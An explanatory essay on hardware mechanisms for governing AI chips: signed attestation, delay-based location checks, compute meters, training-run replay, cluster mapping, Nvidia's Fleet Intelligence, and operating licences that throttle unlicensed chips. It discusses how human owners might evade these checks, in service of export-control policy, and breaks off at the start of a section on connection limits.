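# AI chip mechanisms that produce evidence and those that enforce restrictions

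## AI chips and how a chip can prove something about itself

AI chips are processors that do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Data centres use them by the thousand, and many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts who may buy the most powerful chips, and researchers have proposed building compliance features into the chips themselves.

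These features either produce evidence or enforce restrictions. An evidence-producing mechanism generates records that others can check, without changing what the chip can do. Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. A restriction-enforcing mechanism blocks or slows the chip unless a condition holds. For example, hardware in an iPhone stops people from installing unauthorised applications. Both examples appear in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report's terms for the two functions are "verification" and "operating licenses".

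### Why governments look to chips

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, requires many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example of what a developer uses to train such a system. The H100 is a data-centre chip that analysts also use as a unit of computing capacity. A researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks these figures, guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold worldwide. Hardware on this scale is easy to notice. In January 2026, when Epoch AI had counted just over 15 million H100-equivalents, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put their power draw above 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City.

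Anyone who has an algorithm or a dataset can copy it and send it abroad in minutes, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing power a workable point of control: large clusters are detectable, sellers can deny people access to hardware, officials can measure computing power, and only a few firms can make the hardware.

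AI chip production depends on a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A government that wanted a feature in every new AI chip would therefore have to persuade or compel only a handful of firms. It could also leave nearly all other electronics alone, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a count that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

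The argument holds only while dangerous capabilities need large clusters. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the computing power needed for a violation keeps falling, finding hidden facilities will be the first task to become impossible.

Existing chips are a further difficulty because new hardware features would not reach them, although O'Gara and colleagues point out that some mechanisms might need only a software update that uses security features already in the chip. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but the rest is harder to account for. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten find hundreds of thousands to millions of chips with no known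 owner.

### Export controls and diversion

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods to certain places or buyers. The US Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has applied such rules to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022 and has revised them several times. The latest revision took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two main changes for chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Shipments anywhere in the world also need one if the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

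Officials decide whether to grant an export licence before the chip ships. Afterwards they depend on paperwork, the buyer's word and occasional visits. Export controls themselves give them no way to confirm who is using the chips after the sale or to detect when chips are diverted through a third country. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the controls work only if someone can do both.

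Diversion, the movement of chips to a place or user that their export terms forbid, has been large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

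One American prosecution shows how after-sale checks can fail. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of March 2026, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that it repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped large quantities of them to China. When the manufacturer's own compliance staff came to audit the stock, they allegedly saw a warehouse of non-working replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the auditors recorded 2,107 servers. Just before a later Commerce Department inspection, a broker and others allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas. The broker pleaded guilty in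 November 2026. A co-founder of the manufacturer has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large.

If the allegations are right, the auditors relied on boxes and labels, and labels can be removed. An identity built into the silicon would be much harder to transfer. Congress is considering a requirement along these lines. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where their advanced AI chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

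### The key and the firmware

On-chip evidence depends on digital signatures. A signing device has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. The device uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that message with the matching private key, but cannot use the public key to produce a valid signature.

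A chip's private key must be installed before the owner receives the chip, or the owner could swap the chip's identity. Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 at manufacture, according to a RAND report that Ansari summarises. An isolated circuit called the security module uses the private key without exposing it to the rest of the machine. The maker registers the matching public key so that an outsider can tie a signature to one particular chip. Engineers call the small part of the chip that holds the key its root of trust, because all the chip's other security claims depend on it. Anyone who copied the key could use an ordinary laptop to forge the chip's signatures.

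A report signed with a genuine key can still be false, because the security module signs what the chip's software passes to it. An owner who controlled that software could get a real signature on a false statement. The critical software here is the firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip and runs its basic functions, and it is protected by secure boot. When the chip powers up, unchangeable code installed at the factory checks the maker's signature on the firmware, and the firmware runs only if the signature is valid. The chip also computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character is altered. The hash is a type of measurement, which is any reading that a chip takes of its own state.

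### One attestation exchange

An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity or state, signed with a key held inside the chip. Suppose a regulator wants to check a chip that a data-centre company in Malaysia bought last year. The steps below follow O'Gara and colleagues' scheme and add the random challenge they describe for location checks.

1. The regulator's computer generates a long random number, *r*, and sends it over the internet to the server that houses the chip.
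2. The chip collects its measurements, *m*. In the simplest case *m* is just the hash of the firmware now running.
3. The security module computes a signature over both values, *s* = Sign(private key, *r*, *m*), and the server sends back *m* and *s*.
4. The regulator takes the public key registered for that chip and computes Verify(public key, *r*, *m*, *s*). The result is "true" only if the matching private key signed exactly this *r* and this *m*.
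5. The regulator compares *m* with the maker's list of hashes for approved firmware.

Without the random number *r*, the company could store one valid reply, sell the chip, and send the regulator the same reply every month. Because *r* is new each time, an old signature fails at step 4.

A successful check shows that something holding the private key replied after the regulator sent *r*. If the key has never left the chip, the chip itself replied. If secure boot also worked, the chip was running approved firmware at that moment. The replica servers in the warehouse could not have passed because they contained no working chip and no key.

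The same check would not have shown where the real servers were, because a conspirator could have forwarded the regulator's number to a diverted server in China and relayed its genuine answer back through the warehouse. To catch this, the regulator also has to time the reply, which is the basis of location verification.

The exchange also doesn't reveal what the chip computed earlier or who was using it. Further measurements can fill some of these gaps, such as a protected count of the operations the chip has performed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the goal as trustworthy attestations about who is running what, where and how much, provided the hardware itself is trustworthy. But even a chip that reports everything about itself can't rule out the existence of other chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn of selective reporting, in which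 a developer submits accurate records from some of its chips and leaves others out.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

A regulator may also want to know about the work done on a chip, for example whether a developer ran a required safety test on a model. The regulator could inspect the model, but developers have strong commercial reasons to refuse. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is meant to resolve this conflict. It is a protected area of a processor whose code and data should be inaccessible even to the machine's owner, the operating system and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one machine among several customers. Many modern processors have a TEE, including Nvidia's H100.

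In the safety-test case, the regulator and the developer first agree on a test program. The developer loads the program and the model into the TEE. The chip hashes the program, runs it, and signs the hash together with the result and the regulator's random number. The regulator recognises the hash and can conclude that the unaltered program produced this result. The regulator sees nothing of the model except what the program was written to output.

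Ordinary attestation shows which firmware a chip is running, and a TEE can also show which program ran and what it output. Neither shows that the inputs were genuine. A developer could load a harmless model for the test and sell a different one, unless the attestation also includes a hash of the model and someone checks that hash against the model being sold. Ansari judges that workload attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before a regulator could depend on it.

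### Who takes part, and who holds the chip

The owner buys the chips and keeps them in a data centre. It may train its own models on them or rent them to a separate developer. The chip maker installs the key and signs the firmware, and everyone else has to trust that it did both properly. The verifier, which could be a regulator, a treaty body or the chip maker, checks the chip's records. Mechanisms that enforce restrictions may also need a licence issuer, which signs the permissions that keep a chip running. CNAS expects the issuer to be the chip maker or a regulator, so the chip maker could end up installing the keys, checking the records and issuing the licences.

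Once a chip is delivered, its owner has physical possession of it. The maker gives it up at the sale, and the verifier may see it only during inspections. The party whose compliance is in doubt therefore keeps the chip in its own building for years, with whatever laboratory equipment it can afford.

Commercial attestation developed under easier conditions, in which nobody expects a chip's owner to open it up and extract its key. A company that rents cloud computing wants assurance that hackers, other customers and prying staff cannot read its data. The cloud provider owns the chips and wants to give that assurance because it helps sell the service. When Google checks its own servers, the owner and verifier are the same company.

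CNAS cautions that makers do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues add that the same components would face far more determined attacks once export controls or a treaty relied on them. Even in commercial use, their security record is mixed, and Ansari describes a series of successful attacks on SGX, an Intel TEE. Ansari thinks the gap between cloud-grade attestation and attestation that could withstand a hostile state is substantial but narrowing. In 2024 CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of technical work.

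## Mechanisms that only produce a record

A chip's compliance record is useful to a verifier if nobody can forge it, it leaves nothing out, and it reveals no more than the verifier needs. A forged record describes something that never happened, such as a reply from a chip that is no longer in the building. An accurate but incomplete record can mislead if the owner did the forbidden work somewhere the record doesn't cover. Limiting disclosure matters because developers and cloud companies will resist any check that exposes their models or their customers' data.

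Digital signatures protect records fairly well against forgery, since a false entry requires either the chip's key or control over what the chip measures. They do much less to ensure that records are complete, because the chip's owner can still withhold entries. This weakness affects all four designs described below, which record a chip's location, the amount of computing it has done, the course of a training run, and the connections between chips in a cluster.

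### Location from signal delay

Timing a chip's reply exposes a smuggler who relays the regulator's challenge to a chip in China, because the message takes longer to travel there and back. GPS would work less well because, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through data-centre walls.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme that relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers in known places. For example, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would check a chip that should be in Malaysia.

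1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number, and its server sends the signature back.
3. The landmark notes the time of arrival and verifies the signature.
4. The landmark stores the chip's identity and the elapsed time, and can sign the entry so that nobody alters it later. The regulator, or whoever runs the landmarks, reads these entries.

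No signal travels faster than light, so the elapsed time *t* limits the distance *d* between landmark and chip. The signal has to go out and come back, which gives

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2,

where *v* is the signal's speed. Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km. Light in glass fibre is about a third slower, at 200,000 km per second, so the same reply through fibre puts the chip within about 1,000 km. Only the 1,500 km limit holds whatever the owner does, because a radio or satellite link can carry a signal at close to full light speed. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. A round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds at light speed, so a reply in 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out.

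A long delay proves almost nothing about where a chip is, because the owner can hold back a reply for as long as it likes and network congestion can also slow it. A chip across the street from the landmark could take 100 milliseconds to reply, a delay consistent with any distance up to 15,000 km. Delay can therefore show that a chip is near the landmark but not that it is far away. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

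Export rules forbid chips from being in certain places, but a regulator using this method can't directly prove that a chip is in one of them. It can only ask the owner to show that the chip is somewhere permitted. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the measurements can't rule out a restricted location, the regulator could assume the chip is there. Honest owners with poor connections would then come under suspicion, and the researchers list reducing these false alarms as an open problem.

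Real replies are also slower than the formula assumes because cables take indirect routes, routers queue traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A chip 50 km away might take 10 milliseconds to reply, and the verifier would learn only that it is within 1,500 km. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

A verifier can also narrow the area by estimating distance from the usual speed of internet traffic in the region, but this gives up the physical guarantee. If traffic usually covers 100 km per millisecond, the verifier would read a 10-millisecond round trip as a distance of 500 km. An owner who rented a direct private fibre line could produce the same round-trip time from a chip 900 km away. O'Gara and colleagues recommend many landmarks and repeated measurements against this attack. They also cite a 2024 protocol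 that still works when an attacker controls some of the landmarks.

Timed location checks fail if the owner has copied the chip's private key, because a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer every challenge on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

Delay-based location is the closest of the four designs to use. The main early study is *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. According to Ansari, it proposed several dozen landmarks and estimated that the system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Ansari rates the software-only version as near-term. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours timed checks, backed by physical inspections. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary in favour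 of the Chip Security Act, reports that the method has been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s.

Industry has been more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Both statements appear in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

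The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* also opposes the bill, and objects that delay-based methods are often unreliable for pinpointing a location. The methods are imprecise, but a regulator doesn't need an exact location to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. The objection is stronger near a border with a restricted country, where O'Gara and colleagues think satellite links might be needed. The imprecision also protects the owner, since the regulator learns the chip's rough location and sees none of the data on it.

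### Counting computation

A compute meter counts something that rises as the chip works. O'Gara and colleagues list candidates including clock cycles, energy used, bytes moved to memory and multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step in the matrix arithmetic of AI models. The researcher James Petrie favours clock cycles because they are relatively easy to track and harder to tamper with. But they overstate the work done, because the clock keeps ticking while the chip waits for data. A verifier can use them to set an upper limit on the arithmetic the chip performed.

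The count has to be kept in a protected counter that can only go up and that holds its value without power. At regular intervals, the chip signs a log entry containing its identity, the current count and an entry number. Each entry in this usage log can also include a hash of the previous one, so that removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. With these protections, the owner can store the log on ordinary disks. The owner could still delete the most recent month of entries without breaking the chain. To detect this, the regulator sends the chip a fresh random number and asks it to sign that number together with the current count. If the log ends before reaching that count, entries are missing.

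A regulator can compare the total with a legal threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. If 10,000 of them averaged 40% of that rate for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, they would perform

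10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

which is right at the threshold. At present regulators depend on developers to report such figures themselves. Ansari finds no independent technical check on them in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

The total reveals little about a developer's model, and for the same reason it can't show whether the chips trained one large model or answered questions from millions of users. Other measurements can help distinguish the two, because frontier training tends to involve many chips running steadily near their peak and exchanging data in regular patterns. Ansari describes classifiers that used signals such as power draw and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. These tests took place in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an owner who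 disguises the work, for example by adding irrelevant computation. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers.

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that an owner might attack. They might be good enough for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies, which already record chip-hours for billing.

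A more secure proposal, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), from Petrie and colleagues, would put a second processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data going to and from the AI chip would pass through this guarantee processor, which would do the counting. It is unknown how much this would slow the chip. In April 2026, Ansari judged that on-chip metering still needed research and development, citing an earlier review that found no working prototypes. After development, it might take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature.

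### Replaying a training run

A count of operations shows how much training took place, but some rules would depend on what the training consisted of, such as whether the developer used a prohibited dataset. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check a developer's account of a training run. His method builds on proof-of-learning, earlier work by Jia and colleagues.

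Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Someone who has the weights from one point in training, the training code and the next batches of data can recompute the weights at a later point. Shavit's scheme relies on this, and Ansari describes the scheme's main steps.

1. During training, firmware on the chip periodically takes a snapshot of the weights and computes its hash.
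2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer keeps the full snapshots and a list of the data used between them.
3. Inspectors later collect the logs from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's declared history of the run, called a training transcript.
4. The inspectors rerun some of the stretches between snapshots and check that each one leads to the next snapshot.

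The hashes prevent the developer from falsifying its training history afterwards, because different weights would have different hashes. If a sampled chip's log contains a hash that matches no declared run, the developer has to account for an undeclared run.

Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so inspectors would test a random selection. Suppose a developer has falsified 50 of a run's 1,000 stretches. Inspectors who rerun 60 stretches have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false one, using 6% of the original computation. If the developer has falsified only one stretch, the chance drops to 6%. Random replay is therefore much better at catching an invented run than at catching one doctored step in a real run.

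The comparison is also inexact, because computers round numbers and the rounding changes with the order in which thousands of chips add their results together. An honest rerun can differ slightly from the original, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a developer could try to hide alterations within that tolerance. In a large run, each chip also holds only part of the model and may process only part of the data. O'Gara and colleagues list checking datasets under these conditions as an unsolved problem.

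The logged hashes reveal practically nothing about the model, but a replay needs the actual weights and data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle solve this, but Shavit thought it would require too much computation at this scale. He instead proposed running the checks on a neutral cluster of computers that both the developer and the verifier trust. This may be reasonable for a regulator and a domestic company, but two rival governments would first have to settle who built the cluster's chips.

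In FlexHEG, a later design, the guarantee processor would itself record the amount of computing used and hashes of the training data. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but warn that the first ones may have to be less secure and apply only simpler rules. In April 2026, Ansari rated both FlexHEG and training transcripts as needing research and development. Shavit had left efficient protocols with proven security to future work.

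### Mapping a cluster

Frontier training needs many chips with fast connections between them. A regulator who receives usage logs from 8,000 chips would like to know whether another 4,000 took part in the training run. A cluster-configuration proof is meant to show this by recording which chips are connected to each other.

When two chips in a cluster connect, each checks the other's identity as a regulator would in an attestation exchange. Each chip can then sign a list of the chips it has authenticated and send it to the verifier, who joins the lists into a map of the cluster. Suppose chip A's list contains B and C, while B's list contains A, C and D. If the owner has submitted nothing from D, the verifier can see that a chip is missing, which no single chip's usage log would show.

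No single component has information about the whole cluster. Network switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and a server's main processor is similarly limited, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Management software from Nvidia and other suppliers shows data-centre operators the whole cluster, but the operators control that software and could alter its output. Technicians also regularly replace failed chips in large clusters, so any map of the cluster needs frequent updates.

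An owner can also connect chips by routes that the map doesn't cover. Data can leave a chip through the server's main processor, though more slowly than over the fast links between chips. A developer can train on two supposedly separate clusters and exchange only averaged updates between them. A few compromised devices could carry this traffic, whereas faking the usage logs would require tampering with every chip. Training methods that need little communication make the problem worse. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (individual weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but if the methods scale up, a map of one building will become less and less useful for estimating the size of a training run.

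O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips so only chips with the right keys can take part. The verifier could then tell which chips were in the cluster by checking which had received keys. The H100 has encryption hardware for its connection to the server but would likely need more for NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips. O'Gara and colleagues expected later generations to include it, since customers want to protect models that run on several chips at once. In 2025 they still considered it an open question how to identify different kinds of device securely and how to combine the results into one system. The supporting parts are therefore commercial products or nearly so, but the proof itself is still a research proposal.

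### Why it is hard to prove that nothing else ran

Signed counts that add up to 10²⁵ operations show that an owner's chips did at least about that much work. To show that the owner did no more, the verifier must establish that each counter records every operation its chip performs and that the owner has no other chips. A well-protected counter can establish only that its own chip's operations are all recorded.

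For chips the verifier knows about, subtracting the operations the developer can explain from the metered total works quite well. FlexHEG's designers call this compute accounting. Suppose the meters on 10,000 declared chips show 10²⁵ operations in a month, and the developer provides training transcripts that explain 95% of them. At most, the remaining 5 × 10²³ operations went into undeclared training on those chips, a twentieth of the EU threshold. The regulator can accept this without finding out what the remainder was for. The method requires that the developer can't use the same operations to explain two runs, and FlexHEG's design includes protection against this.

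Evidence about unknown chips has to come from outside the chips. A registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction would help, and Ansari considers one feasible in the near term. Electricity use is a rough cross-check. If a building draws enough power for 12,000 chips and its owner declares 10,000, an inspector has a reason to visit. But an inspector can't tell AI training from climate modelling by power readings alone, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A developer could also rent the extra computing from several cloud companies, none of which would see the total.

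### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Data centres already collect large amounts of information about their chips, mostly as telemetry, a stream of readings such as temperature, power draw and utilisation that software sends to the operator. Telemetry helps an operator who wants accurate figures, but a verifier can't assume that the operator wants them to be accurate. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines ordinary telemetry with some signed evidence, and the US government may soon rely on it in audits.

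Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring the health of a fleet of GPUs. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server, and it sends readings to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. The agent can't change how the GPU operates. Nvidia also wrote in the announcement that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The agent is open source, and Nvidia (2026) released version 1.2.1 on 28 April 2026.

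Fleet Intelligence was optional for everyone until Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require the software for neoclouds based outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the export-control agency. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is a small fraction of those in use.

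Customers have a good deal of control over what the software reports. According to Nvidia's usage instructions, an administrator can stop the agent, withdraw a machine from the service with one command, or run the agent offline and save the readings to a file. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* lets customers decide how long the service keeps their data; the default is 365 days. Customers also sort their machines into "compute zones" such as data centres, states or countries. A new machine appears as "Unassigned" until someone gives it a zone. Because customers choose the zones, a dishonest customer could place a machine in Malaysia on the dashboard after shipping it to China.

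The same software may allow a stronger location check. An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location, with results comparable to those of other internet-based services (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). The user guide and usage instructions describe the zones but no timed check. Nvidia has declined to say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

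The signed part of Fleet Intelligence is an integrity check, which runs daily or on demand. According to Nvidia, the agent collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the values expected for approved firmware and returns a pass or a fail. This is real attestation, and a customer couldn't produce a pass with an empty box or a replica. The check is available only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. H100s, from the older Hopper generation, can send telemetry through Fleet Intelligence but don't get the check.

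An outsider such as BIS could reasonably treat a pass as evidence that a genuine chip with approved firmware responded to the check, if it trusts Nvidia, which makes the chip, installs the key, sets the expected values and runs the service. It would also need to get the result directly from Nvidia, because customers can download their inventory as a spreadsheet and could edit it before sharing it. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

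The temperature, power and utilisation figures are less trustworthy because they pass through software on a machine that the customer administers, and Nvidia describes chip signatures only for the integrity measurements. A customer could modify the public code to send false readings. Even if the readings are accurate, the dashboard lists only the machines that the customer has enrolled.

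## Mechanisms that block or slow the chip

A record may show a regulator that a chip has left Malaysia, but it doesn't stop the new owner from using the chip. Mechanisms that enforce restrictions would make the chip work badly for that owner, or not at all. The most developed proposal is the operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down. Other proposals limit how many chips can work together or where a chip will run.

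### How an operating licence works

Many researchers call the idea offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that someone can carry the licence to the chip on a physical drive. The idea comes from the CNAS report and from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The RAND team wanted hardware features that could justify exempting some chips from export controls. O'Gara and colleagues summarise the RAND licensing scheme in three parts: a licence that sets an amount of work, a meter that counts it, and a throttling action for when the licence runs out.

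Intel already sells something similar. Under its On Demand scheme, customers buy licences that unlock extra features in server processors they already own.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design for AI chips. A version simplified to a single circuit works as follows.

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero and it can't do useful work.
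2. The chip generates a long random number, and the owner's server sends it to the licence issuer, such as a regulator.
3. If the issuer approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that random number and sends the licence back.
4. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which the maker has built into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
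5. The allowance falls by one with each operation.
6. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Licensing reverses the roles in an attestation exchange. The chip supplies a random number and the regulator signs a licence containing it, so an owner can't reuse last month's licence. The chip holds only a public key, so a thief who opened it up would find no secret for forging licences. Forging them would take the regulator's private key, which can license any chip in the scheme.

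The chip is off by default and needs a signed licence to run, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown building, behind metal shielding, with no internet connection. To stop a chip, the issuer doesn't sign its next licence.

Designers can choose how severe the throttling is. If unlicensed chips ran at 1% of their normal speed, a stolen cluster of 10,000 chips would do the work of 100, and a month-long training run would take more than eight years. The chip could also lose just one ability, such as fast transfers to memory.

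Whom a licence restricts also depends on what it meters. A licence that counts data sent between chips would run out fastest during training spread over many chips, and would hardly affect someone using a single chip. Counting clock cycles, as Petrie prefers, is enough if the aim is only to turn chips on or off.

### A firmware version for chips already sold

Petrie's embedded design needs new chips, but an earlier proposal could work on existing ones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence check that the chip's maker would deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at somewhat under 2 billion cycles per second, so it would use up this allowance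 in about a week.

The firmware version doesn't need a random number, because the chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any used before. The chip stores the highest number so far in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could restore an old copy and reuse a licence. Petrie suggests tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these available. If each licence used one fuse and the chip had 100 left, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover a five-year life.

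The easiest way around a licence check in firmware is to reinstall an older version that the maker signed before adding the check. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. Nvidia's documentation lists secure boot and rollback protection for the H100, and Petrie infers that the chip has the essential features, though it isn't clear how much secure memory is free. If any release has a flaw, an owner could still keep exploiting it by refusing later updates.

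In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment up to a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to three years. Nvidia set a partial precedent in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on its chips. Petrie thinks that restriction was probably harder to build because it had to distinguish mining from other work.

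Owners would also have to install the update. A government could require them to install it, or the chip maker could make it a condition of the warranty. Regulators could approve future chip purchases more easily for owners who had updated. Owners would prove they had updated by attestation, in which the chip signs a report of its new minimum firmware version.

The main weakness of the firmware version is physical attack. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rates its resistance to tampering as low. Petrie accepts that it is vulnerable, but argues that an attacker might need expensive equipment and find it hard to repeat the attack reliably on thousands of chips. That argument is reasonable if the firmware is a stopgap against smugglers, but much weaker if the attacker is a government with its own chip laboratories.

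### Thousands of small off-switches

In the firmware version, an attacker who defeats one check controls the whole chip. The embedded off-switch instead consists of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. Each also does a small job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending a data packet left or right depending on the first bit of its address. When a block's allowance runs out, the block stops doing its job and the chip's results become faulty. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them.

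The blocks take up little space. Most of each one is circuitry for checking signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates in a compact design that Petrie cites. At four transistors per gate this comes to 36,000, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the complete block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%

of the chip, assuming that the added transistors are packed as densely as the rest. The figure leaves out the engineering work. Designers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout without delaying the signals around them, and Petrie concedes that this could complicate the physical design. A flaw in the blocks could also stop a chip whose owner has a valid licence.

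Each renewal sends data out of the building, which some owners won't like. Each block's random number takes up 16 bytes, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes and one with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes and expects concern about leaks, especially in data centres with no outside connection. An owner can't easily confirm that a string of random-looking digits contains no hidden message.

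A mathematical weakness in the signature method would defeat all 10,000 copies of the same block at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip, including some that could withstand attack by a quantum computer. One variant stores secret keys on the chip instead of using public-key signatures. An attacker could steal those keys, though each block could have a different one.

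Ansari points out that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, with no tamper-proof boundary around them. FlexHEG, which puts a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, is easier to harden but reintroduces a single point of failure. Neither design is ready to install. In 2024, Petrie expected a hardware-based licence check to take two to four years and proposed starting with firmware, under the same approval process.

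### Limits on connections between chips

A chip stops working entirely when its licence expires. A connection limit leaves each chip running at full speed but prevents the owner from combining enough of them to train a frontier model.

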